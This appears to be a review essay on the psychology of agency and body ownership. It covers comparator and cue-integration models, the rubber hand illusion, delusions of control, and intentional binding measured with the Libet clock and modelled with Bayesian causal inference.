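A comparator needs a command, a prediction and feedback, and it is hard to identify all three in thought. *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations* argues that motor prediction could contribute to the sense of agency for inner speech. This is plausible if silent speech uses some of the same mechanisms as speaking aloud, because the forward model would then have a command to copy. It is less plausible for a mental picture or a sudden realisation. A person who could predict exactly what she was about to realise would seemingly have realised it already.

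The model also explains little about distant outcomes. If a woman mails a job application and gets the job three weeks later, she may well feel that she caused this, but no copy of the command to her arm predicted the offer. Hila (2025), in *An Enactivist Approach to Human-Computer Interaction*, objects that the comparator works on the time scale of movements, whereas people also keep track of goals over much longer periods. If we extended "prediction" to cover any expectation about the future, the efference copy would play no part in the explanation, and the theory would be much like Wegner and Wheatley's, in which people feel responsible for events that fit their earlier thoughts.

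It is also unclear why a match should feel like authorship. Someone listening to a clock can correctly predict the next tick without feeling that they produced it. A defender of the model could reply that only predictions from one's own motor commands count. But then the command itself would explain most of the difference between acting and listening to a clock, and the match would show only that nothing had interfered. The model also doesn't explain why there is any experience at all. *What makes us conscious of our own agency?* points out that standard theories list the mental representations that cause the sense of agency and treat that sense as one more representation in the chain. A thermostat compares a desired temperature with an actual one, and engineers can build forward models into robots, but neither fact is much reason to think that these machines feel in control.

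Perhaps people feel nothing in particular when an action's result matches the prediction. *From action intentions to action effects* notes that people rarely have an intense experience of agency but clearly notice when an action goes wrong. If the comparator mainly signals mismatches, high ratings of control might mean only that people noticed no mismatch. But mismatch detection can't fully explain the sense of agency either. According to Hila, patients with parietal lobe damage who cannot detect mismatches between their actions and what they see still report a normal sense of agency.

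### Weighing several cues

Welniarz, Worbe and Gallea (2021), in *The Forward Model*, suggest that the mismatch signal passes to prefrontal areas of the brain, which combine it with context and beliefs to form a judgement of agency. Cue integration theories develop this idea by treating the comparator's output as one cue among several. In these theories, people rely most on the cues that are most reliable at the time.

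Researchers on perception have a standard formula for this. If several cues give estimates of the same quantity, and their errors are independent and centred on the true value, the most precise weighted average gives each cue the weight:

wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²)

Here σᵢ² is the variance of cue i, a measure of how widely its estimates scatter. The sum runs over all cues, so the weights add up to 1.

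Suppose a dot on a screen partly follows a woman's hidden hand and partly follows a recording. Comparing prediction with feedback gives an estimate that her hand controls 7 tenths of the dot's movement, with a variance of 1. The general look of the movement gives an estimate of 5 tenths, with a variance of 4. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives weights of 1/1.25 = 0.8 and 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so the combined estimate is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6 tenths. If her hand goes numb and the variance of the first estimate rises to 16, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8, and the combined estimate drops to 5.4 tenths, even if her actual control has not changed.

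A background belief can act as another cue. Suppose somebody has told the woman how much control people usually have in this task, and that information also has a variance of 4. The original weights of 0.8 and 0.2 then become two thirds and one sixth, and the belief gets the remaining sixth. This could explain how people can have a sense of agency over outcomes they have no useful motor prediction for, since the other cues then get all the weight.

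The theory's flexibility is also its main weakness. Schreiner and colleagues complain that if the comparator fails to predict people's ratings, a supporter can always say that people gave it no weight on that occasion. The formula allows a stricter test, in which researchers first measure how reliable each cue is on its own, then calculate the weights, and only then check whether people's ratings follow them. Without those measurements, the claim that people use several cues is probably true but doesn't rule out much.

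### Ease of choosing

One such cue, how easy it is to choose the action, is available before the action has any result. In *Subliminal priming of actions influences sense of control over effects of action* (2010), Wenke, Fleming and Haggard had people press a left or right key, after which a coloured patch appeared. Shortly before each press, the experimenters flashed an arrow pointing towards one of the keys, too briefly for participants to notice. When the arrow matched the key they pressed, the choice was easier and participants reported more control over the colours that appeared.

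Participants might have judged their control by the speed of their own presses, since an easier choice is usually a faster one. Chambon and Haggard (2012), in *Sense of control depends on fluency of action selection, not motor performance*, separated ease from speed by changing the timing, so that an arrow pointing towards the correct key slowed the response instead of speeding it up. Participants still felt more control after those arrows. Their sense of control seems to have depended on how smoothly they selected the action, before the arrow slowed their response.

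The comparator model, which explains agency by what happens after a command, doesn't predict this result. However, participants gave their ratings after seeing the colours, so the experiments show that something before the feedback affects the later ratings, but not whether people already felt more in control as they pressed. Ease of choosing also doesn't guarantee control, because someone can easily decide which key to press even if neither key is connected to anything.

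## Ownership of bodies and actions

People feel that a hand resting on a table is their own, even though there is no command to copy and no movement to predict. The comparator therefore can't fully explain how people recognise their own bodies. Researchers study body ownership mainly by getting people to feel ownership of a hand that isn't theirs.

### The rubber hand illusion

In the rubber hand illusion, which Botvinick and Cohen introduced in 1998, a participant looks at a rubber hand while a screen hides their real one. An experimenter strokes both hands with paintbrushes at the same time. *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* (Slater and Ehrsson, 2022) reports that most people who get the illusion do so within about 10 to 15 seconds. If the strokes are more than about 300 milliseconds out of step, most people don't get it.

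Matching strokes don't seem to be enough to produce the illusion, though. Braun and colleagues describe one study in which people reported some ownership of a bare table, but less than of a rubber hand, and several others that found no illusion for objects such as a wooden block. Turning the rubber hand 180 degrees, so that it no longer lines up with the participant's arm, also usually weakens the illusion.

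Researchers most often measure the rubber hand illusion with a questionnaire. Participants rate statements, such as that the rubber hand felt like their own, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The questionnaire also includes statements, such as that their real hand was turning "rubbery", to identify people who agree with everything.

Another measure is proprioceptive drift, a shift in where people feel their hidden hand to be. They point to it before and after the stroking, and the second estimate is usually nearer the rubber hand. But drift is not the same as ownership. Rohde, Di Luca and Ernst (2011), in *The Rubber Hand Illusion*, write that the two "do not go hand in hand". Abdulkarim and Ehrsson (2015), in *No causal link between changes in hand position sense and feeling*, moved participants' real hands mechanically and concluded that the felt position of the hand does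 not cause the feeling of ownership. Kirsch and Kunde (2022), in *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, describe a similar shift when people steer a cursor with a hidden hand and the experimenter rotates the cursor's path. People feel that their hand moved more in the cursor's direction than it did, though they presumably don't think the cursor is part of their body.

Researchers can also threaten the rubber hand with a knife or needle and measure the electrical conductance of the participant's skin, which rises with sweating. Seeing a knife come down is alarming even when the rubber hand doesn't feel like one's own, so they compare the response with the one that follows when the real and rubber hands are stroked out of step.

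### Moving the rubber hand

The classic rubber hand illusion involves no movement by the participant, so it can't show how ownership relates to agency. In *Moving a rubber hand that feels like your own*, Kalckert and Ehrsson (2012) therefore had participants put their right hand in a box with a wooden hand on top. Both hands wore matching latex gloves, and a thin rod through the lid joined the two index fingers. When participants tapped their index finger, the wooden finger tapped too.

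In the active condition, participants tapped about once a second. In the passive condition, they relaxed while the experimenter, out of sight, moved both fingers by means of the rod. In each condition the wooden hand either lined up with the participant's arm or pointed the opposite way. One group of 32 people rated their experience from −3 to +3, and Kalckert and Ehrsson measured drift in another 32:

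| Who moves the fingers | Wooden hand | Ownership | Agency | Drift towards the wooden hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Aligned | 2.12 | 2.52 | 0.77 cm |
| Experimenter | Aligned | 1.57 | −0.61 | 0.60 cm |
| Participant | Rotated | −0.62 | 2.20 | −0.35 cm |
| Experimenter | Rotated | −0.91 | −1.50 | 0.00 cm |

When the experimenter moved the aligned hand, participants felt that it was theirs but not that they were moving it. When participants moved the rotated hand themselves, they felt in control of it but didn't feel that it was theirs. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Given only the first result, agency could have been a stronger form of ownership, but the second counts against this because participants felt agency without ownership. *Neural Substrates of Body Ownership and Agency during Voluntary Movement* reports the same double dissociation in a later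 experiment.

The two experiences still affect each other, as de Haan and de Bruin would expect. Participants reported somewhat more agency over the aligned hand than over the rotated one. Their ownership and agency ratings also correlated (0.50) when they moved the aligned hand, but not detectably in the other conditions.

In a separate experiment with 20 people, Kalckert and Ehrsson detached the rod and moved the wooden finger half a second after the participant's. Ownership ratings fell to −0.99, but agency ratings fell only to 0.66, well above the −0.61 of people whose finger the experimenter moved. Kalckert and Ehrsson suggest that people who intend to move tend to take the movement they see as their own, and that a mismatch then weakens this impression.

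Participants who tapped with the rod attached did move the wooden finger, although they were wrong about owning the hand. Their high agency ratings may simply be correct judgements that they caused the movement.

### Patients who disown what they do

Damage to the frontal lobes or to the fibres that join the two halves of the brain can cause anarchic hand, in which one hand makes complex movements that the patient doesn't intend and struggles to stop. The neuropsychologist Sergio Della Sala has described a patient whose left hand, to her dismay, picked up leftover fish bones at dinner and put them in her mouth. Such patients accept that the hand is theirs and that it is moving, but deny that they are moving it. The condition separates the sense of ownership from the sense of agency, and the missing sense of agency seems to reflect a real loss of control.

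In a delusion of control, a symptom of schizophrenia, patients believe that someone or something else is making them move. In 1970, the psychiatrist C. S. Mellor reported that one patient agreed that the hand and arm that moved, and the fingers that picked up a pen, were their own, but denied controlling them. The patient felt like a puppet on cosmic strings. Such patients accept that the limb and its movement are theirs, but not that they are causing the movement. Unlike an anarchic hand, however, their limbs generally do what the situation calls for. It seems that people can lose the sense of agency while largely keeping the ability to control their movements.

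If a faulty comparator causes these delusions, patients who have them should not perceive their own touch as weaker than someone else's. Blakemore, Smith and colleagues (2000) tested this in *The perception of self-produced sensory stimuli in patients with auditory hallucinations and passivity experiences* ("passivity" covers delusions of control). Psychiatric patients and healthy volunteers rated a touch on the left palm that either they or the experimenter produced. Healthy volunteers and patients without hallucinations or passivity experiences rated their own touch as less intense and less tickly than the experimenter's. Patients with these symptoms rated the two about the same.

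The comparator explanation predicts this result, but the group with symptoms included people who heard voices, so the result isn't specific to delusions of control. Missing attenuation can't be enough to cause the delusion, because healthy people who produce a force with a slider also show no attenuation and don't conclude that somebody else is moving them. The explanation also doesn't account for why patients blame another agent instead of just finding the movement odd. Kalckert's doctoral thesis, *Moving a rubber hand*, reports the opposite effect, with people prone to delusions giving higher ratings of agency when somebody else moved the hand. Unreliable predictions might explain both errors if they make people depend more on other cues.

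Thought insertion is harder to interpret. In Gallagher's view, the patient who attributed thoughts to Chris kept ownership of them and lost only agency. Braun and colleagues instead list thought insertion as a loss of ownership of thoughts. We can point to an arm and ask separately whose it is and who is moving it, but we can't point to a thought in this way. A patient who insists that the thoughts are Chris's also seems to be disowning them in some sense.

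A missing sense of authorship also can't fully explain thought insertion. People don't usually feel they are the author of a tune stuck in their head, but they don't think someone else put it there.

All three conditions involve some kind of ownership without agency. The reverse case would be a patient who feels in control of a limb but denies that it is theirs. Patients with somatoparaphrenia, which usually follows a stroke, deny that a limb is theirs, but the limb is typically paralysed, so they have little control to feel. Most evidence for agency without body ownership therefore comes from healthy people controlling objects such as the rotated hand.

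### Claiming somebody else's movements

Healthy people can also mistake another person's hand for their own. In *Volition* (1963), Nielsen had people draw a straight line while looking at their hand in a box. On some trials, they unknowingly saw another person's gloved hand in a mirror, in the same place as their own. They took this hand for theirs, and when it strayed from the line, they steered their real hand the other way to compensate. They often felt that their hand was moving against their will, which briefly made them somewhat like a patient with an anarchic hand.

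Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman (2004), in *Vicarious Agency*, came closer to getting people to claim an action as their own. Participants watched themselves in a mirror while someone behind them reached forward, so that this person's arms appeared where their own would be. The arms made a series of gestures. Participants who heard the instruction for each gesture beforehand reported more control over the arms than those who didn't, although they had not moved their own.

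The comparator alone can't easily explain this, because participants who kept still sent no command that would have moved the arms. The result fits Wegner's own theory better, since each gesture followed a matching thought. But the effect was modest, and average ratings were still below the middle of the scale. Participants may also have given higher ratings because the instructions made the gestures predictable, without feeling that they had made the gestures themselves.

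### Whether people report what they expect

Ratings of ownership may have a similar problem. Lush, Botan and colleagues (*Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, 2020) gave 353 people the rubber hand illusion and also measured their hypnotisability, or how readily they experience what somebody suggests to them. For each extra point of hypnotisability, on a scale from 0 to 5, ratings of the illusion were 0.57 points higher and drift was 0.58 centimetres greater. Lush and colleagues suggest that participants pick up on what the experimenter expects and, without faking, produce a matching experience.

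Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, reanalysed the same data. People who were more hypnotisable had also given higher ratings when the strokes were out of step, which is supposed to prevent the illusion. The link with hypnotisability disappeared once they subtracted those ratings. Even the least hypnotisable quarter of participants reported the illusion when the strokes matched. Fiorio, Modenese and Cesari (2020), in *The rubber hand illusion in hypnosis provides new insights*, had found that highly hypnotisable people reported more ownership overall, but that matching the strokes made about as much difference to them as to others.

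In a published reply, Lush and Seth (2022) object that the subtraction doesn't remove the effect of expectations, because people expect more to happen when the strokes match. Participants who can't produce the experience might give the answer they think the experimenter wants. Lush and Seth also looked at the questionnaire statements separately and found that participants agreed fairly strongly that they felt the touch on the rubber hand (1.9), but much less that the hand was theirs (0.7). They estimate that only the most hypnotisable 31% would clearly agree that the hand was theirs.

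Drift may not avoid the problem. Lush, Seth and Dienes (2021), in *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures*, described the procedure to 140 people and showed them a video of it. Without being touched, these people predicted that their hand would seem to drift 4.5 centimetres after matching strokes and 1.7 after out-of-step ones. They were right that matching strokes would produce more drift, but they greatly overestimated the amount. Participants in the 2020 study who were given no hint about which strokes would work better showed average drifts of 0.93 and 0.38 centimetres.

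Expectations probably raise some ratings, but they are unlikely to explain the whole illusion. In another reanalysis of the 2020 data, Slater and Ehrsson found that matching the strokes mattered two to three times as much as hypnotisability or expectations. A single rating may measure expectations poorly, so this result is not decisive. Ehrsson and colleagues also cite experiments in which the illusion faded gradually as the delay between the strokes grew. Lush and Seth reply that expectations could affect those results too, but this is hard to believe for delays participants don't notice.

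The moving version is open to the same criticism, since participants could see when the wooden hand was the wrong way round. However, a general readiness to agree would not explain its results, because it should have raised the ownership and agency ratings together. Participants would have needed separate expectations about each. The low agency ratings in the passive condition need no special explanation, since people usually know when they are not making a movement themselves.

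### Two meanings of owning an action

Even an unbiased answer is hard to interpret if the question is ambiguous. "That movement was mine" can mean that it happened in my body or that I made it. Gallagher uses "ownership" only for the first, but when we tell people to own their actions, we mean the second. So one writer could say that patients with delusions of control keep ownership of their actions and another that they lose it, even if both agree about what the patients experience. Similarly, words that somebody else inserts into a language model's turn are the model's only in that they appear there.

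Defenders of the distinction can reply that it was meant to remove this ambiguity by using "agency" for authorship. That works if researchers ask separately whose hand moved, who moved it, and whether that person meant to. But Kalckert and Ehrsson counted a statement about location, that participants sensed their finger moving where the rubber finger moved, as a sign of ownership. One of their statements about agency began "Whenever I moved my finger", which makes little sense to someone whose finger the experimenter is moving.

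Kirsch and Kunde go further and explain the illusion without any special notion of ownership. They think the brain combines what people see with what they feel, giving more weight to the more reliable signal, as it does when people look at an object they are holding. This could explain drift well, but it is less clear why people would say that the rubber hand is theirs, since the same process shifts the felt position of a hand towards a cursor without making the cursor seem part of the body.

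## Intentional binding: how it is measured and what it found

Intentional binding is the apparent shortening of the interval between a voluntary action and its effect. It is widely used as an alternative to ratings of control, because participants judge only the timing of events. Some researchers prefer the term "temporal binding", which leaves open whether intention is involved.

### Reading a clock

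The clock method used to measure intentional binding is much older than the finding. In the 1880s, Wilhelm Wundt studied attention by asking people where a clock hand was when they heard a click (Moore and Obhi, 2012, *Intentional Binding and the Sense of Agency*). In the 1980s, Benjamin Libet used a similar clock to find out when people first felt the intention to flex a wrist. *Beyond the “urge to move”* (Wolpe and Rowe, 2014) puts the average answer at about 200 milliseconds before the movement, by which time the brain had already begun preparing for it. Binding experiments use Libet's clock to ask people when they acted and when the effect occurred, but usually not when they felt the intention to act.

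A typical experiment has five steps:

1. A single hand travels round a clock face on a screen once every 2,560 milliseconds.
2. In one baseline block, the participant presses a key at a time of their choosing and no tone follows. They then report where the hand was when they pressed.
3. In another baseline block, a tone plays at a random time without any key press, and the participant reports where the hand was when they heard it.
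4. In the "operant" blocks, each key press produces a tone, often 250 milliseconds later. The participant reports the time of the press in one block and the time of the tone in another.
5. The researcher subtracts the actual time from the reported time to get an error for each trial, averages the errors in each block, and subtracts the baseline average from the operant average.

Here is an example with invented numbers, where a plus sign means that the participant reported the event later than it happened:

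| | Error when it occurs alone | Error when the press produces the tone | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | +10 ms | +30 ms | +20 ms |
| Tone | +15 ms | −35 ms | −50 ms |

Compared with when each occurs alone, the press seems 20 milliseconds later and the tone 50 milliseconds earlier, so the interval between them seems 70 milliseconds shorter. If the real delay was 250 milliseconds, the baseline errors would put the two events 255 milliseconds apart, and the operant errors would put them 185 milliseconds apart.

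The subtraction is necessary because people misread the clock even when only one thing happens. Someone who always judges tones to be 15 milliseconds later than they are will do so in both kinds of block, so the error cancels out. But the subtraction can't remove an error that arises only when a press comes before the tone. *A spatial-attentional mechanism underlies action-related distortions of time judgment* proposes one such error, in which the press draws attention to the clock hand early, so people report an earlier clock position for the tone.

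The shifts are also small on the clock face. If we divide the face into 60 units, like the minutes on an ordinary clock, the hand crosses one unit in about 43 milliseconds. A shift of 20 milliseconds is less than half a unit, which helps explain why researchers need so many trials.

### Voluntary presses and forced twitches

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras named intentional binding in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (2002). Nine right-handed adults took part. In the voluntary condition, they pressed a key with their right index finger whenever they chose. In the involuntary condition, the researchers made the participant's right hand twitch with transcranial magnetic stimulation, using a coil against the head to deliver a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex. In the sham condition, the researchers moved the coil to another part of the head, where it clicked audibly but caused no movement.

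Each of these events occurred alone in baseline blocks and 250 milliseconds before a tone in operant blocks. With a separate baseline for the tone, this made ten blocks of 40 trials per person. The average shifts were:

| First event | Shift of first event | Shift of tone | Change in perceived interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | +15 ms | −46 ms | 61 ms shorter |
| Forced twitch | −27 ms | +31 ms | 58 ms longer |
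| Sham click | −7 ms | −8 ms | 1 ms shorter |

A voluntary press and its tone seemed closer together in time, whereas a forced twitch and its tone seemed further apart. The pattern of shifts in perceived time differed significantly between the three conditions (p = 0.022), but this test doesn't establish each shift separately, and nine people is a small sample for effects of this size.

In a second experiment, 12 students judged only when the tone came, which was 250, 450 or 650 milliseconds after their key press. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, the tone seemed 97, 35 and 11 milliseconds earlier, respectively, than when it played alone. When the three delays came in random order, it seemed 32 milliseconds earlier at the shortest delay but 4 and 16 milliseconds later at the other two. Binding was therefore strongest when the tone came soon and at a predictable time. The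 97-millisecond shift was about twice the 46 milliseconds found with the same fixed delay in the first experiment, which had nine participants, so the size of the effect can vary a lot between small groups.

### Why binding looked like a mark of intention

In the first experiment, the right hand moved before the same tone, at the same delay, in both the voluntary and the involuntary condition. The involuntary twitch didn't produce binding, so a movement followed by a tone isn't enough to produce it. The sham condition suggests that hearing two events in a regular order isn't enough either. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain has a specific process for binding intentional actions to their effects, and that this process helps create a coherent experience of one's own agency.

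They also considered several more mundane explanations. A change in the speed of some internal clock would not easily explain why the interval shrank in one condition and grew in another. Their best estimate was that attention alone can shift the perceived time of an event by 12 milliseconds, less than most of the shifts they found. Electrodes over the finger muscle showed no sluggishness that would explain why presses seemed later when a tone followed.

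Still, a twitch from a magnetic pulse differs from a key press in more than intention, because it surprises participants and they cannot prepare for it. When the twitch occurred on its own, participants judged it to be 83 milliseconds later than it was, compared with 6 milliseconds for a voluntary press. Haggard and colleagues themselves suggested that the surprise might explain the repulsion.

A 2003 experiment by Haggard and Clark, which Moore and Obhi describe, came closer to isolating the intention. Participants prepared to press the key, but on some trials a magnetic pulse triggered the same movement before they could do so. Binding was significantly weaker on those trials, although participants had meant to move and did move. This suggests that full binding requires an intention that leads to the movement in the normal way.

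Expecting a tone also affects binding. In a 2008 experiment by Moore and Haggard, also in the review, a key press produced a tone on either 75% or 50% of trials. Presses that produced no tone seemed later when tones were more common, which suggests that prediction plays a role. But when the chance of a tone was 50%, presses that produced one seemed later than presses that didn't. Participants could not have predicted which presses would produce a tone, so the tone must have changed the perceived time of an action that was already over. Binding thus seems to depend on both prediction and inference after the event, the two processes that theories of the sense of agency rely on.

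None of this directly links binding to an experience of control. Haggard and colleagues did not ask participants how much control they felt, and Moore and Obhi describe the link as an assumption, though they find the evidence for it compelling. Wolpe and Rowe give a practical reason why researchers wanted a measure that doesn't rely on ratings. People with schizophrenia often claim too many events as their own doing, but they also tend to jump to conclusions, and researchers cannot easily separate the two using ratings. Clock readings may avoid this problem, although Wolpe and Rowe note that people also differ widely in how they use the clock.

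### Estimating the interval directly

Other researchers use interval estimation instead of the clock. The participant estimates how many milliseconds passed between the action and its effect. Moore and Obhi report that these estimates are lower on average for voluntary movements than for passive ones. The method needs only one judgement per interval, and participants don't have to watch a moving clock hand while deciding when to press.

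However, a lower estimate doesn't reveal whether the action seemed later, the effect seemed earlier, or both. That distinction matters because several studies with the clock have found that the two shifts don't correlate across people, which suggests they have different causes. Most people also have little idea what 250 milliseconds feels like, so their answers partly depend on how they use numbers.

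In a third method, interval replication, people press a key twice to reproduce the interval instead of giving a number. *Method matters* (Silver, Tatler and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with estimation in an online experiment. Some participants pressed a key and saw an on-screen button go down between 200 and 2,600 milliseconds later. Others only watched a drawing of a hand press the button, which then changed colour. Each participant used one of the two methods. The difference between acting and watching depended on the method and on the length of the interval, and the two methods often gave opposite patterns. They should have shown a similar difference if they measured the same effect.

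The experiment has its own weaknesses. It compared different people in each condition, and the researchers excluded 74 of the 210 participants, mostly because their answers suggested that they weren't doing the task properly. It also provides little evidence about the laboratory version with a clock. Still, the results suggest that estimation and replication aren't interchangeable, at least online, although many researchers treat them as if they were.

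### How large the effect is

The largest recent summary of the clock method, *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), combined 75 published studies. The shift of the action was modest and the shift of the outcome was large. Both were greater for more voluntary actions, which supports the original claim that volition matters, though on average and as a matter of degree. The shift of the outcome also depended on whether people saw, heard or felt the outcome, whether it was pleasant, and how long it was delayed. This fits the idea that the two shifts have partly different causes.

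The size of a binding effect in milliseconds means little by itself. In five experiments, Ivanof, Terhune and colleagues found more binding when the clock hand moved faster, while the number of markings and the length of the hand made no significant difference (*Examining the effect of Libet clock stimulus parameters on temporal binding*, 2021). A faster clock shouldn't make people feel more in control of a tone, so researchers can't directly compare shifts from experiments with different clocks.

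A standardised effect size, d, is the average shift divided by a standard deviation, which makes results easier to compare. Tanaka (2024) tested 76 people online in *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*. With a delay of 250 milliseconds, d was 0.30 for the key press and 0.29 for the tone, both fairly small, and 0.64 for the two shifts together. Tanaka had aimed for 80 participants, almost nine times as many as in the first experiment of 2002. Other researchers had found that 80 was enough to detect shifts of the typical size in a 2019 meta-analysis by Tanaka and four colleagues.

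### Binding as a guess about causes

Legaspi and Toyoizumi (2019), in *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency*, explain binding as a by-product of the brain making reasonable estimates from noisy signals about when the press and the tone occurred. If the brain assumes that the press caused the tone, and that such effects usually come after a certain delay, it can use each signal to help estimate the time of the other event.

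The model has three ingredients: a prior belief about how likely it is that the action caused the outcome, the noise in each timing signal, and an expected delay between cause and effect. First, the brain weighs up whether the action caused the outcome. The prior belief counts in favour, and a mismatch between the signalled interval and the expected delay counts against. If it decides that the events are unrelated, it takes both signals at face value. If it decides that the action caused the outcome, it adjusts them:

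t̂ₐ = τₐ + (σₐ²/V)(τₒ − τₐ − μ)

t̂ₒ = τₒ − (σₒ²/V)(τₒ − τₐ − μ)

Here τₐ and τₒ are the times the signals indicate for the action and the outcome, t̂ₐ and t̂ₒ are the adjusted estimates of those times, and μ is the expected delay. σₐ² and σₒ² are the variances of the two signals, and V is their sum plus the variance of the expected delay. The estimate based on the noisier signal shifts more, much as less reliable cues get less weight in theories of cue integration.

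Legaspi and Toyoizumi set the expected delay at 230 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 10. In the 2002 experiment, the standard deviations were 66 milliseconds for voluntary presses and 72 for tones. If the signals for press and tone are 300 milliseconds apart on one trial, 70 more than expected, the perceived press moves about 32 milliseconds later and the perceived tone about 38 earlier, leaving them almost exactly 230 milliseconds apart. If the signals are only 200 milliseconds apart, the same formula moves the perceived events further apart.

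This accounts for the results in the three conditions. In the baseline blocks, participants judged that tones came 15 milliseconds later than they did, voluntary presses 6 later, sham clicks 32 later and twitches 83 later. With a real delay of 250 milliseconds, the signals should therefore be about 259 milliseconds apart for a press and its tone, 233 for a click and its tone, and 182 for a twitch and its tone. A pull towards 230 milliseconds shortens the first interval, barely changes the second and lengthens the third. Legaspi and Toyoizumi gave the press and the twitch the same prior belief in causation, 0.9. In their model, the twitch and its tone seem farther apart than the baseline judgements predict because people perceive the twitch late, and the lack of intention has no further effect.

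The model reproduces the directions of the effects but not all of their sizes. A pull towards 230 milliseconds could shorten an average of 259 by at most 29, but the average reported interval in the voluntary condition was 198, which is 61 shorter. Legaspi and Toyoizumi also chose the value of 230 because it produced the right directions, so the match with the 2002 results is weak evidence for the model. They claim only that it reproduces those results qualitatively.

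### Testing the model on individual people

Tanaka's experiment was a harder test of the model. Participants pressed a key and heard a tone after 0, 250 or 500 milliseconds, in random order. He fitted 12 models to each person's answers and chose the best one by a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable parameters. Eight of the models were versions of Bayesian causal inference. Two combined the signals whatever the gap between them. Another averaged the two times whenever the gap was below a fixed limit. In the last, the false-report model, there was no illusion, and people occasionally reported the time of the wrong event.

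A version of Bayesian causal inference was the best fit for 56 of the 76 people. The false-report model was the best fit for 15, the fixed-limit model for five, and the models that always combined the signals for nobody. This is good evidence that people don't merge the two times automatically. It is weaker evidence for the Bayesian approach, because eight of the 12 models were versions of it, which gave it more chances to fit best.

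The false-report model's success suggests that some of the binding measured with the clock method may come from people reporting the wrong event. When Tanaka pooled everyone's answers, this model fitted best, with people reporting the wrong event on about 4% of trials. With a 250-millisecond delay, reporting the tone's time instead of the press's on 4% of trials makes the average reported time of the press 10 milliseconds later. The opposite mistake, at the same rate, makes the average reported time of the tone 10 milliseconds earlier. Together they produce 20 milliseconds of apparent binding with no change in when people perceived either event. Once Tanaka removed the 15 people whose answers best fitted this model, two Bayesian versions did best.

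Tanaka's results also cast doubt on the expected delay of 230 milliseconds. Interval shortening occurred even when the tone came at the same moment as the press, whereas an expected delay of 230 milliseconds would have produced lengthening. The best group estimate of the expected delay was close to zero, as if people assumed that their actions take effect at once. But if people expect no delay, the model should predict binding for the forced twitch too, and it can no longer explain the repulsion. Tanaka suggests that people who hear the tone after exactly 250 milliseconds on every trial, as in 2002, may come to expect about that delay, which would resolve the problem. Researchers could test this by repeating the twitch experiment with varying delays.

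If some version of the model is right, binding could change because of how strongly people believe they caused the tone, how soon they expected it, or how clearly they perceived the action or the tone. An intention could affect binding by changing any of these.

### Removing the intention, the movement or the tone

Binding experiments assume the intention and measure only what follows it. In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) could study all three stages, and remove each of them, in a single participant. He was a 27-year-old man who had been unable to move his hands since a spinal cord injury eight years earlier. Surgeons had implanted 96 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls the hand. A computer program, the decoder, used the activity there to detect when he was trying to close his hand, and electrodes then stimulated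 his muscles to close it.

The participant held a ball, and a tone played 300 milliseconds after his hand squeezed it. On each trial he watched a Libet clock and reported one of three times: when he had intended to move, when his hand had moved, or when the tone had sounded. "Intention" here means an urge or attempt to close the hand now, rather than a plan for later. To remove the intention, the researchers stimulated his muscles at arbitrary times. To remove the movement, they switched off the stimulation, so he tried to close his hand and heard the tone, but his hand stayed still. To remove the effect, they left out the tone.

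The reported times, relative to when his hand moved or would have moved, were:

| | Intention | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| All three stages present | −597 ms | −526 ms |
| No intention | – | −355 ms |
| No movement | −796 ms | – |

He reported every event about half a second early, perhaps because of his injury or his years of practice with the implant, but the order and spacing of his reports were sensible. With all three stages present, he reported the intention 71 milliseconds before the movement and the tone 314 milliseconds after it. The movement seemed 171 milliseconds later without an intention, and the intention seemed 199 milliseconds earlier without a movement. Noel and colleagues conclude that an intention and the movement it produces are perceived as closer together in time, a new form of binding.

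A simpler explanation of the first change is that he noticed unintended movements late, as the participants in 2002 did with their twitches. His sense of his fingers' position was impaired, so he may have judged when his intended movements happened partly by when he tried to make them. This would still be binding of the kind the Bayesian model describes, but it would not require a special link between intention and action.

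The results give less support to the original form of binding. Removing the intention had no detectable effect on when the tone seemed to occur, although the tone had shown the largest shift in 2002. Because the unintended movement seemed later and the perceived time of the tone stayed roughly the same, the two should have seemed closer together without an intention, contrary to the 2002 result. In a supplementary analysis, Noel and colleagues report only a partial replication of binding between actions and effects.

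They also found that activity in his motor cortex began to rise, on average, 14 milliseconds after the moment he reported intending to move. The uncertainty is about 120 milliseconds either way, so the result doesn't show which came first, but it suggests that his reports of intention weren't arbitrary.

The 12 sessions, about 35 hours in total, produced many measurements, but all came from one man, so they can't show how people differ. He had also used the implant for more than five years, and Noel and colleagues warn that controlling his hand through it may have strengthened the binding between intention and movement. They propose repeating the experiment with healthy people, using interfaces that don't require surgery.

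## Whether intentional binding depends on intention

Intentional binding would be a poor sign of agency if it were just as strong when a machine pressed the key. In the 2002 experiment, binding occurred after voluntary presses but not after forced twitches. But the presses were also more predictable, and more likely to look like the cause of a tone. Binding may therefore depend on intention, on the impression that one event caused the other, or on more basic features of the events, such as how predictable they are and how much attention they attract. These explanations make different predictions about two comparisons:

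| Comparison | Intention | Causation | Predictability and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A voluntary press and an equally predictable press that the person didn't intend, both of which produce a tone | More binding for the voluntary press | About equal | About equal |
| A voluntary press that seems to produce an effect and one that doesn't seem to | More binding when the press seems to produce the effect | More binding when the press seems to produce the effect | About equal |

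### Causes that nobody intended

Buehner and Humphreys (2009) found no binding after intentional actions that didn't cause the event that followed. *Intentional binding* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024) cites this as evidence that binding requires a causal link. The finding suggests that an intention to act is not enough to produce binding.

Buehner then tested whether an intention is even necessary, by having a machine press the button. Hoerl, Lorimer and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Binding, Causation, and Agency*, report that people in this 2012 experiment still showed binding, though less than when they pressed the button themselves. (Buehner is one of the paper's seven authors.)

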